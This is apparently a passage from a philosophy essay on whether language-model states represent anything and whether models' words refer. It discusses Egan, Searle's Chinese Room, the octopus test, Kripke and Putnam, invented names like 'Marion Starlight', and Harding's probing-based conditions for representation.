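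Current methods mostly assign content by use or by correlation. In one study, researchers found activations that helped a language model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They edited the model so that it answered "Rome", and it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This is evidence about use, but the edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when the question began with Rome, so it is doubtful that they changed a general belief. Probes rely on correlation, and researchers can train them only on cases where they already know the right answer. A newer method, the sparse autoencoder, uses a second network to redescribe a model's activations as a short list of active features, which nobody chooses beforehand. But a feature that is active whenever a model flatters someone need not be a concept of flattery, since people can flatter without thinking about flattery.

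The frog's problem would also arise in a thought log. Suppose a feature is active when a model reads computer code with security flaws. We could log that the model judges the code unsafe, or that it judges the code to be of a kind programmers call unsafe. Chalmers would need a rule for choosing between these entries, whereas Egan would let the choice depend on what the log is for. Someone who wants to know whether the model will miss a new kind of flaw can find out by testing it on flaws programmers haven't noticed yet, without choosing an entry. Chalmers would still want the log, because he thinks a purely computational account may predict what a system does without explaining why.

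### What is left for thought experiments to do

If content is a gloss, the verdict that Swampman has thoughts reflects how we like to describe things that behave like people. The theory proper of his brain would be the same if everyone decided that he has no thoughts. On the constraint reading, the verdict was supposed to limit what the relation between a state and its content could be, but Egan denies that there is any such special relation. On the evidence reading, the verdict is weak evidence, because people would probably say that Swampman has thoughts no matter which theory of his brain were true.

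The same is true of the coincidental map of London. The verdict on it may be evidence of when people find the word "represents" natural, and a theorist choosing a gloss has some reason to care about that. On Shea's account, Swampman's states could come to represent things once he starts interacting with his surroundings, and Egan herself calls this a "welcome result". On her own view, it can be welcome only in the sense that the account fits how scientists would want to describe him.

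Someone can ignore these verdicts without thinking that content is the interpreter's description. Shea, who thinks that content is real, says that intuitions about the frog have "almost no probative value" and relies on causal facts instead.

The verdict on Swampman is more useful to interpretationists, because the case tests which facts an interpreter may use. If only present behavior matters, Swampman has almost all of Davidson's beliefs, but Davidson thought that the past matters too. Chalmers includes a network's history among the facts an interpreter may use, so his approach could in principle produce different logs for a trained model and its accidental copy.

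Egan also offers her own thought experiment, in which a visual mechanism on Earth has states that correlate with edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact copy has states that correlate with shadows, which help animals there to see. An editor wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Sales fall on Earth because readers need an appendix to learn how people see edges. Egan concludes that we choose contents to suit a local audience.

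This case requires only a prediction about what readers would find useful, not a verdict about what the copy really represents. But the prediction could be right even if the mechanism on Earth really does represent edges. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that a state can have a genuine meaning in one system even if a similar state would mean something else in another. The same kind of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, depending on where someone installs it.

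### Whose mistake is it?

A frog that swallows a pellet goes hungry whether or not anyone describes it. Frogs presumably made such mistakes long before there were biologists, so error seems to be a fact about the frog, not something that exists only in a biologist's description.

Egan can accept that everything that happened to the frog is independent of us. A pellet, rather than the usual cause, made its state fire, and the frog got no food. All of this belongs to the theory proper. But Egan thinks that sorting such events into accurate and inaccurate ones depends on us. Coelho Mollo (2017) similarly argues in *Content Pragmatism Defended* that we can ask whether a state misrepresents something only after we have chosen a content for it.

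Shea objects that correlations alone don't explain why eating counts as a success and going hungry as a failure, whereas a history of selection does. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, doubts that cognitive science has to explain this. Meteorologists explain hurricanes without explaining why they are bad. Psychologists have found that people who see the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when they list furniture. Writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. Rupert still thinks explanations of such behavior involve representations, so he supports Egan on success but not on content.

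The reply is less convincing when the theorist's choice of content makes no difference. Suppose a researcher uses an electrode to trigger the state in a frog that is sitting in an empty box. The box contains no fly, food or small dark moving thing, so the state is incorrect on every content Egan considers. A realist could say that the state's content is somewhat indefinite but that the state is definitely wrong in this case. This would fit Orlandi's complaint that our inability to say exactly what a state represents doesn't show that its content depends on our interests. It also challenges the first step of Egan's argument, which requires a definite answer in every case. Egan could still say that "the state fired without any of its usual causes" describes everything that happened. This seems defensible for a frog, because we can predict just as much without calling the state wrong.

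This view is harder to apply to people, because theorists choose a gloss to suit their aims, and those aims themselves have content. Neander objected that Egan therefore explains one kind of content by relying on another. Coelho Mollo replies that the account covers only states simpler than beliefs and desires, and that a different theory, perhaps an interpretationist one, could cover the theorist's aims.

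Egan now treats all ascriptions of content to mental states as glosses. She compares ascribing a belief to measuring a temperature, since an object at 20°C doesn't have the number 20 inside it. Orlandi answers that we could just as well have used Fahrenheit, but it is unclear what the other scale would be for the belief that it is raining. A realist will also ask why ascribing this belief picks out the state that makes people act as if it were raining, and not one that makes them laugh uncontrollably.

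A further difficulty is that scientists have to believe the theory to use it, and Egan wants the theory proper to be true whatever gloss we choose. If their beliefs could be correct only relative to someone's gloss, it would be hard to explain how they could simply be right about the frog. The more modest view treats content as a gloss only for frogs and perhaps for language models. It avoids this difficulty as long as the people who supply the gloss have beliefs that are true or false without one.

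## Do the words a language model produces refer to things?

The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no beliefs and does not itself refer to anyone. A language model's words might also refer to things even if nothing inside the model is about anything, or if the content of its states is only a gloss, as Egan thinks. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, therefore distinguish what a written word refers to from what an agent refers to. A playwright can refer to Queen Elizabeth by hinting at her without writing her name, which may require beliefs and intentions. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, also defends only the claim that a model's words refer, and assumes that the model has no mental states like ours.

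The best-known thought experiments about machines and language are mainly about understanding, so they support conclusions about reference only with an added premise.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with very detailed rulebooks. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which Searle can't read. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes that the rulebooks prescribe, and passes them back. To the people outside, it seems that someone in the room understands Chinese. As Gubelmann (2024) explains in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Searle's target was the theory that the mind is a computing system. Applied to language models, the argument goes as follows:

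1. The man in the room follows the program and does not understand Chinese.
2. A computer that ran the program would do nothing relevant that the man doesn't do.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding a language.
4. A language model only runs a program.
5. Therefore a language model does not understand language.

Few people dispute the verdict, which is step 1. A common reply is that step 2 wrongly compares the computer with the man, who is only one part of the room. The whole room, including the rulebooks, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebooks, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Another reply puts the room inside a robot with sensors, which matters more now that many chatbots also process images. Gubelmann reports general agreement that adding sensors doesn't help, because the man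 would receive their signals as more symbols he can't read.

Step 4 is easier to attack, because a model has a history as well as a program. Davidson would accept step 3, since he held that Swampman at first understands nothing, even though its brain does everything that Davidson's does. But he thought that a history of interacting with the world supplies the missing understanding. Someone who agrees can ask whether training supplies it too.

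If we judged that the man or the room understands Chinese, Searle's argument would fail. But we still wouldn't know whether language models understand anything, because their programs may be nothing like his rulebooks.

Suppose one of the slips says, in Chinese, that horses eat grass. One of its characters refers to horses even though the man doesn't know it, because the character means "horse" in Chinese and the people who wrote the rulebooks knew that. Similarly, the words in a letter refer to things even if the courier can't read them. So even if Searle is right about understanding, a model's words might still refer to things.

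### The octopus test

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller designed a similar case in 2020 with language models in mind. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A's messages in B's place.

Bender and Koller predict that A will discover the octopus's deception when a bear attacks and A begs for advice on fighting it off with some sticks. The octopus won't be able to help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Bender and Koller also judge that the octopus doesn't know what words such as "coconut" mean, even if it uses them perfectly.

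The prediction is a poor test. Gubelmann cites the objection that most people would also be useless in this emergency, although they know what sticks are, and adds two more islanders, C and D, who are experts at fighting bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listened to them long enough, it could give A excellent advice without ever seeing a stick. Chatbots have learned from a great deal of text about bears and can give such advice too.

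Bender and Koller argue that even an octopus with perfect answers doesn't know what its words mean. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus receives only form, and they think nobody can learn a relation from just one side of it. They say the same about models trained only on text.

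Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that arguments of this kind need the premise that syntax alone cannot produce semantics, which Søgaard treats as an empirical claim that might be false. A language model can't memorize all its training text, so it needs another way to guess the missing words, and Søgaard thinks that "such guessing requires semantics". The comparison between the octopus and the model could also fail if the developers used pictures or people's ratings of the model's answers, since the octopus gets neither.

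If we judged that an octopus with perfect answers does know what "coconut" means, Bender and Koller's general argument would contain a mistake. But the usual verdict, that the octopus doesn't know, doesn't settle what the word refers to when the octopus sends it. Koch therefore thinks the octopus test is not a good test for reference.

### Kripke's names and Putnam's Twin Earth

Many philosophers once held that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. In Searle's version, "Aristotle" refers to the person who fits enough of a weighted list of descriptions, which might include having taught Alexander and having written the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke used two kinds of cases to argue against such theories.

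In cases of ignorance, the speaker knows too little to single out the person named. Many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which was also true of many others, but they still refer to Cicero when they use his name. In cases of error, the speaker's beliefs about the person are false. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb is wrong about Einstein, and is not talking about whoever did invent it.

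Kripke also imagined that a man named Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and that Kurt Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The only thing many people believe about Gödel is that he proved this theorem. On the description theory, these people refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke held that they refer to Gödel and have a false belief about him. He proposed instead that a name refers to a person because someone first gave that person the name and other speakers passed it along in a chain that leads back to that person.

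In a 1975 thought experiment, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. The people there also call their liquid "water". Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, an Earthling and their twin could have had the same beliefs and images in mind when they used the word. Putnam concluded that the Earthling still referred to H₂O and the twin to XYZ. If so, what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what the speaker's words refer to. This is externalism, the view that reference depends partly on history and surroundings outside the head.

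Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), carry these results over to language models. They imagine that Luke reads an article whose only content is the false sentence that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but when he repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. Their argument is roughly this:

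1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never met him and knows nothing true about him.
2. It refers to Peano because the word has a history that leads back to him.
3. The names in a model's training text have such histories too.
4. A model that learns a name from this text produces a word with the same history.
5. So the word "Peano" in the model's output can refer to Peano.

Step 1 is the verdict that Luke's word refers to Peano. If it didn't, a model's ignorance of the world would also count against its words referring. A defender of the description theory could still say that a name in a model's output refers to whoever fits most of the descriptions the model produces with that name, but would then have to explain how the words in those descriptions refer.

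Step 2 claims more than the thought experiments support. Kripke's examples suggest that speakers can refer to something without knowing facts that identify it, and Putnam's suggests that what is in speakers' heads is not enough to determine what their words refer to. But every speaker in these examples is a person trying to use a word as others do, so the examples don't suggest that a word can refer without anyone having a mind.

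Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues against step 2. A word's history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because there was never any XYZ around when people on Earth used the word. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since every encounter with H₂O is also an encounter with oxygen. Adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists doesn't solve the problem, because even chemists don't always use "water" to mean pure H₂O. They use the word differently when they ask for a warm water bath and when they run an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes, and history alone can't settle which of these uses counts.

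This is a strong objection to the idea that history alone determines what a word refers to, but it may not affect models much. The word "water" could refer to water rather than oxygen because of something about the people who introduced it, such as their interest in the liquid they drank. Later speakers who borrow the word don't have to fix its reference again, and perhaps a model doesn't either. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have the right intentions or if borrowing a word doesn't require any intentions, but doubts that either is true.

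### Whether a word needs an intention behind it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore what language models produce has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ordinary conversations. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because Sita intended it to, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

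Other sentences leave even more open. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to every word. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and they could mean different things in endlessly many possible languages. Even in English, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada. They think a speaker has to select one set of conventions, although this doesn't take conscious thought. When someone says "bat", it is enough that their concept of the animal, rather than of the sports equipment, led them to say it.

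If we judged that Sita said something true, because her listeners understood her to mean the sports equipment, the example would no longer support the first premise. Even the usual verdict shows only that an intention can determine which of two meanings applies, and leaves open whether something else could do so when there is no intention. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank's computer sends an automatic message to "Samuel". The name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

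To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model breaks text into tokens that often aren't meaningful units, and that it gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about animals or baseball. The same kind of network can process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and they think it has no information about which of these its vectors encode. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway and expresses them, whereas a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks one partly at random.

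The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that the model starts with. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that older systems represented "bank" by the same vector everywhere, but in a transformer, attention adjusts the vector to the context. So the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves soon differs from the one in a sentence about baseball. Pointing out that the network could have processed proteins doesn't help much either, because nerve cells also carry no labels that tell the brain whether a signal began in the eye or the ear. These replies show only that this description of a model's mechanism is not enough to rule out intentions.

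Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why chatbots are so useful if their words mean nothing. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that bats can, you take "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. They say you are pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and that you can still gain knowledge this way. They compare this to reading a sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand. But they expect readers of the ant's trail to agree, if pressed, that it has no meaning. Chatbot users usually don't agree that the chatbot's answers have no meaning, as Cappelen and Dever pointed out about people who ask ChatGPT for directions.

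### Borrowing words without intending to

Kripke himself wrote that when people learn a name, they must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, your use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Ostertag, think this requirement counts against step 2 of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument.

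The verdict on the aardvark seems right, but it concerns someone with a new intention that conflicts with the old use. A model that learned the word "Napoleon" from history books and repeats it in an answer about Waterloo has no such intention. The example counts against the model only if every link in a chain of borrowing needs its own intention, rather than the chain continuing until something interrupts it. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any intention reference requires must be very slight, perhaps only to use words as the community does, and that nobody has clearly shown whether models can have it.

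Koch argues that a language model can refer to things without the intention Kripke requires. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch thinks the requirement is meant to ensure continuity between past and future uses of a name, and that a model's design ensures it just as well. Developers build models to reproduce the patterns in their training text, so a model will keep using "Napoleon" as it is used in that text. Koch applies this argument to proper names and to certain general terms, such as those for natural kinds.

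Pepp goes further in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), arguing, as Millière and Buckner describe it, that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a name. Pepp's evidence includes children's competent use of names and cases in which people refer to someone involuntarily. If a child can refer to Grandpa by repeating a word without any intention about how others use it, the first premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is false.

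*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that the chain breaks during training because a model treats online posts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anything. The essay compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where what the philosophers were saying makes no difference. It relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence, since a model can repeat public descriptions of itself without observing anything.

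Counting names also differs from what a language model does, because a count is a number and doesn't use the names, while a model produces them again in sentences like those it learned from. A photocopier responds only to light and dark, but its copies of a text still have meaning. Meaning seems to depend on whether the process reliably preserves how people used the words, whatever the process responds to.

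Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea for sentences that nobody has written before. Suppose a program copies single words at random from a large collection of text. They think each copied word refers, just as it would on a photocopy. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the word order is accidental. Another program takes this sentence from a biography and replaces the name with one chosen at random, which gives "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original.

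They think language models are more like the second program. A model that learns from intelligible text produces intelligible text, but it would produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. So even a new sentence can get its meaning from the words people wrote and how people put words together.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that go along with intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. A community could have a language with the same sentences as English, at the same frequencies, but with completely different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same words as one trained on English. This is true, but it shouldn't trouble an externalist. A photocopier in that community would also print the same marks as one here, and both copies would have meaning. The two models are much like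 the people on Earth and Twin Earth, who are alike internally but refer to different things.

A model also has to continue the right chain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye worry that if a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information about the name "Muhammad", the name will refer to the boxer even when the model gives a customer named Muhammad his credit score. This is a problem for Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a system's word refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. It is less of a problem if the chain can run through the conversation, because the customer has just typed his own name. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models inherit reference, but adds that a name's history doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee thinks explaining this requires knowing how the model uses the surrounding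 words.

### Reference from the designers

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the chain but still concludes that a model's words refer because of what its designers intended. A thermostat that displays 70.3°F can be right or wrong about the temperature because its makers designed it to show the temperature. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, and on this view, where they succeeded, its words refer to what the answers are about. An accidental duplicate of the model would therefore produce no true statements, just as Davidson thought that Swampman would mean nothing by his words.

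Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for the view that designers' purposes determine meaning. Suppose one team builds a model to calculate how probable sentences are, and another team happens to build exactly the same model as a chatbot. On this view, only the second model produces meaningful text, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd. Søgaard makes a similar complaint about the view that only models fine-tuned with human feedback can refer. If a model was already so good that fine-tuning changed nothing, the versions before and after would be identical, but only the fine-tuned one would refer.

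These objections depend on the claim that identical models can't differ in what their words mean. That claim is hard to combine with externalism, since the twins in Putnam's case are identical but their words differ in meaning. An externalist who accepts it would have to say that where words came from affects their meaning but the designers' plans do not. That might be defensible, because a photocopied page has meaning whatever the photocopier's makers intended.

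### Theories of words and theories of thoughts

Grindrod thinks that much of this debate applies the wrong kind of theory. Some theories explain how thoughts get their content, and others explain how words do. Philosophers often ask whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for thoughts, find that they don't, and conclude that its words are meaningless. But words depend on a language that already exists, so Grindrod argues that something can use them meaningfully without itself being a source of content.

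Grindrod applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers know the person and keep the name in use for them, while consumers only learn the name from others. The friends of a woman called Ana are producers, and someone who has merely heard of her is a consumer. Grindrod thinks models can use names meaningfully but can't act as producers. Grindrod also applies Millikan's account of language, in which a word gets its function from the history of its use among speakers and hearers. A model that reproduces the word could continue this history even if it doesn't meet Millikan's conditions for having thoughts.

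Grindrod's claim is stronger than that of Lederman and Mahowald, who stipulate that only a creature with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words whose meaning is not derivative. Grindrod asks whether a model without such states might still use words itself, in a way that a photocopier doesn't.

Suppose a parrot has learned to squawk "Nero played while Rome burned". Most people would deny that it has said anything about Nero. If this shows that the sounds mean nothing, then mechanical repetition isn't enough for reference, and Pepp is wrong. But a tape recording also repeats the sentence mechanically, and we readily say that the recorded words are about Nero. Perhaps the parrot's sounds have a meaning, but the parrot hasn't used them to say anything. If so, the example counts more against Grindrod's claim than against Pepp's, unless Grindrod can show that models use words in a way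 that parrots don't.

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that reference isn't the main thing about meaning, because "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is nothing obvious for them to refer to. They defend conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. People use their concepts when they write, so their texts contain a lot of evidence about these relations, and a model could learn them without seeing anything.

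Millière and Buckner list several difficulties with the theory. If every connection matters to meaning, changing any part of the network might change the meaning of everything in it. It is unclear how relations among symbols could determine when a sentence is true. A correlation between words is not the same as an inference that someone ought to make. And the philosopher Ned Block, who defended a version of the theory, required concepts to connect perception with action, which a text-only model doesn't do in any straightforward way.

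Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the rules for inferring with "and" give the word its meaning only if the sentences it joins already stand for claims that can be true or false. The rules let us infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer A from "A and B". An electrical circuit can have the same structure, with an output that is on only when both inputs are on, but the circuit doesn't refer to anything.

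Twin Earth is also a problem for conceptual role, at least as a theory of reference. "Water" has the same relations to "drink", "river" and "rain" on both planets, so if Putnam's verdict is right, those relations don't determine which liquid it refers to. His verdict therefore supports Mandelkern and Linzen's view but counts against explaining how a model's words refer by conceptual role alone. If we judged instead that "water" refers to the same things on both planets, Piantadosi and Hill's approach would be more plausible and the appeal to history would have less support.

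### Names that a model makes up

A model can't inherit the reference of a name that nobody has used. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for the person and give some facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, criticized the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though no text in the training data used it for him.

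They consider an even harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it. The parts didn't exist before the model drew them, so no one could have named them earlier.

If models are only devices for passing on what people have written, then people must somehow give these new names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways this could happen and offer an objection to each:

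| Where the reference might come from | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in fine-tuning | Models without this training could probably do the task well enough too |
| The model's designers | An identical model built for another purpose would seem to refer equally well |
| The user who wrote the prompt | The name would still seem to refer if a random process had produced the same prompt |
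| The reader of the answer | People could also learn about the next day's weather from a frog that croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, but its croak wouldn't be a word |

Their own explanation is that the model may have beliefs, desires and intentions, including an intention to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. They rely on interpretationism, and judge explanations that use such states by how accurate their predictions are, how many situations the predictions cover and how easily we can work them out. Saying that a person wants coffee does well by these standards, while saying that an apple wants to fall does badly. Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count the new names as evidence that models have intentions, but they don't claim to have proved it.

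According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp suggests that a model might have a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind, without having full beliefs or intentions about it.

There may also be an explanation that needs neither. "Jack the Ripper" refers to whoever committed certain murders, even though nobody knows who that was. "Marion Starlight" could similarly refer to whoever fits the model's description, and the words in the description, such as "Committee of Public Safety", could have inherited their reference in the usual way. This works only if the description fits one person. Robespierre and other members of the Committee died in the Thermidorian Reaction, and if the description fitted one of the others equally well, something else would have to make the name refer to Robespierre.

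Researchers could test this by stopping a model after such a description, asking it many times who the person was, and checking whether its activations already distinguished Robespierre from the others when it wrote the name. If the activations did, that would support Pepp's suggestion or Lederman and Mahowald's. If the model merely named the most famous candidate when asked, the earlier text might not have referred to anyone in particular.

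### Which arguments need the constraint reading

The skeptical arguments are mostly meant to show that something is impossible. Searle concludes that no program could be enough for understanding, Bender and Koller that no amount of text could be enough for meaning, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye that no words could have meaning without an intention. A few verdicts can support such sweeping conclusions only if they establish what any understanding or meaning must involve, so these arguments depend on the constraint reading. If the verdicts are only evidence, they make the conclusions more likely, but we still have to weigh them against everything else we know about how models work and what they can do. Bender and Koller's prediction about the bear doesn't depend on either reading, because we can test it.

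The case for inherited reference can rest on more ordinary examples. Kripke's judgments about "Cicero" and "Einstein" concern ordinary speakers, and we would have to reject a great many similar judgments to avoid his conclusion that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Photocopies and automatic emails are just as familiar. On the evidence reading, these cases together are good evidence that "Paris" in a chatbot's answer can refer to Paris. They are good evidence even if people disagree about Gödel and Schmidt or about Twin Earth, and surveys can help show whether people do. It is still open whether borrowing a word requires an intention, and on that question Pepp's ordinary examples are stronger evidence than the aardvark case.

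Several objections to particular theories of reference also depend on the constraint reading. One objection to the designer view is that identical models built for different purposes must be alike in meaning. This refutes the view only if that verdict can't be wrong. The same is true of Twin Earth as an objection to conceptual role theories, and of the random prompt and the croaking frog as objections to rival explanations of new names. If these verdicts are only evidence, the rival explanations remain possible, and "Marion Starlight" is weaker evidence that models have intentions than Lederman and Mahowald suggest. Their argument still works in a weaker form, since they presented the new names as evidence from the start.

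## What an internal state must do to count as a representation

Suppose developers train BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and it classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding uses this example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* to show why people who study language models need a substantial concept of representation. Testing the suggestion requires knowing what would make a state inside BERT represent a word as a verb, and what would make that representation incorrect.

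Harding doesn't offer a new theory of content. She takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into an experiment:

1. Information: the state carries information about a feature of the input.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the feature.

### Singular or plural

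A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has matched the verb to "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. One of its states may represent whether the subject is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner explain how researchers could test this.

To test for information, researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to tell the two apart. They then try the probe on new sentences. Harding measures the information that activations h carry about a feature Z as

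I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the feature and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. On average, the probe's loss can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number. A probe that fails shows much less, because a better one might succeed.

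A successful probe can also mislead. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of those statements, so they had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

To test for use, researchers change the activations so that no plausible probe can tell whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model used to choose the right verbs and now often chooses wrong ones, it was using that information. Harding adds that the output has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose after "the man with the children" the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without information about the subject's number, it should give them about 50% each. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still matches the verb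 to the subject, and the researchers have damaged something else.

Such damage is hard to avoid, because the same activations can carry information about several features. An intervention meant to remove information about grammatical number might also disturb information about which words belong together, and that alone could make the model get the verb wrong. Harding therefore asks researchers to train probes for other features too, and to check that the outputs of those probes stay about the same after the intervention. Researchers can't check every feature, so the evidence can only be stronger or weaker, not conclusive.

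Researchers have done part of this. According to Millière and Buckner, when Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model, it got worse at agreement. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained only on text in which subjects stand next to their verbs still chose the right verb when many words separated the two.

To test the third condition, researchers look at the model's mistakes. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". They check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural from the activations. If it does, they shift the activations until the probe classifies the subject as singular, without changing other information. If the model then continues with "is", they have some evidence that its state misrepresented the subject as plural and that this caused the wrong verb. They could also shift BERT's state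 for "waltzes" from verb to noun and see whether the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

### Why these conditions?

Harding defends the conditions by pointing to what they help explain. A system's use of information about grammatical number helps explain why it gets verbs right, and a state that misrepresents the number helps explain why it sometimes gets them wrong. She doesn't appeal to Swampman or the coincidental map.

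A verdict could even count against the first condition. People seem able to think about tree spirits, but no brain state carries information about the presence of tree spirits, since there aren't any. Harding can allow for this because she presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as strict requirements. Dropping the first condition would change few experimental conclusions, since researchers have to find the information about number before they can remove it. Without the second condition, though, every successful probe would have found a representation.

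The third condition is more controversial, and Yetman (2025) leaves it out in *Representation in large language models*. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, if exploiting it enables behavior related to the feature that persists through small changes in circumstances, and if the state helps cause that behavior. Yetman argues that mistakes in a representation don't explain failure by themselves. A driver who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else.

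These examples depend on our judgment that both drivers have a map. But Harding's condition requires only that a representation be able to be wrong, and the examples don't show that a map could fail to meet it. Yetman also points out that knowledge represents the world but can't be false. However, a belief that counts as knowledge would still have been wrong if the facts had been different.

Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), call the third condition redundant for their purpose of finding beliefs. It may also be redundant in most experiments. When researchers make a state read "plural" although the subject is singular, that state is wrong about the subject, provided it is about number at all.

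The experiments can't establish that proviso, because of the disjunction problem. If the state means "a plural subject, or a singular subject followed by a plural noun", then it was correct about "The key to the cabinets", and the researchers replaced a correct state with an incorrect one, although the verb improved. We can reject this odd content if we assume that correct states should generally lead to better outputs, but that is an assumption about what content is for. Millière and Buckner likewise say that a theory of content must supply the standard of correctness before anyone can run the test. Without the third condition, researchers would reach the same conclusions about which activations change the verb, but they couldn't say that the model chose the wrong verb because it was mistaken about the subject.

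### Structural correspondence is cheap

Some researchers claim to have found something more like a map inside a language model. They rely on structural correspondence, a mapping f from internal states to outside things under which

R(x₁, x₂) if and only if R′(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where R is a relation between states and R′ is a relation between things. For example, the state for one event might lie further along some line than the state for another exactly when the first event happened later.

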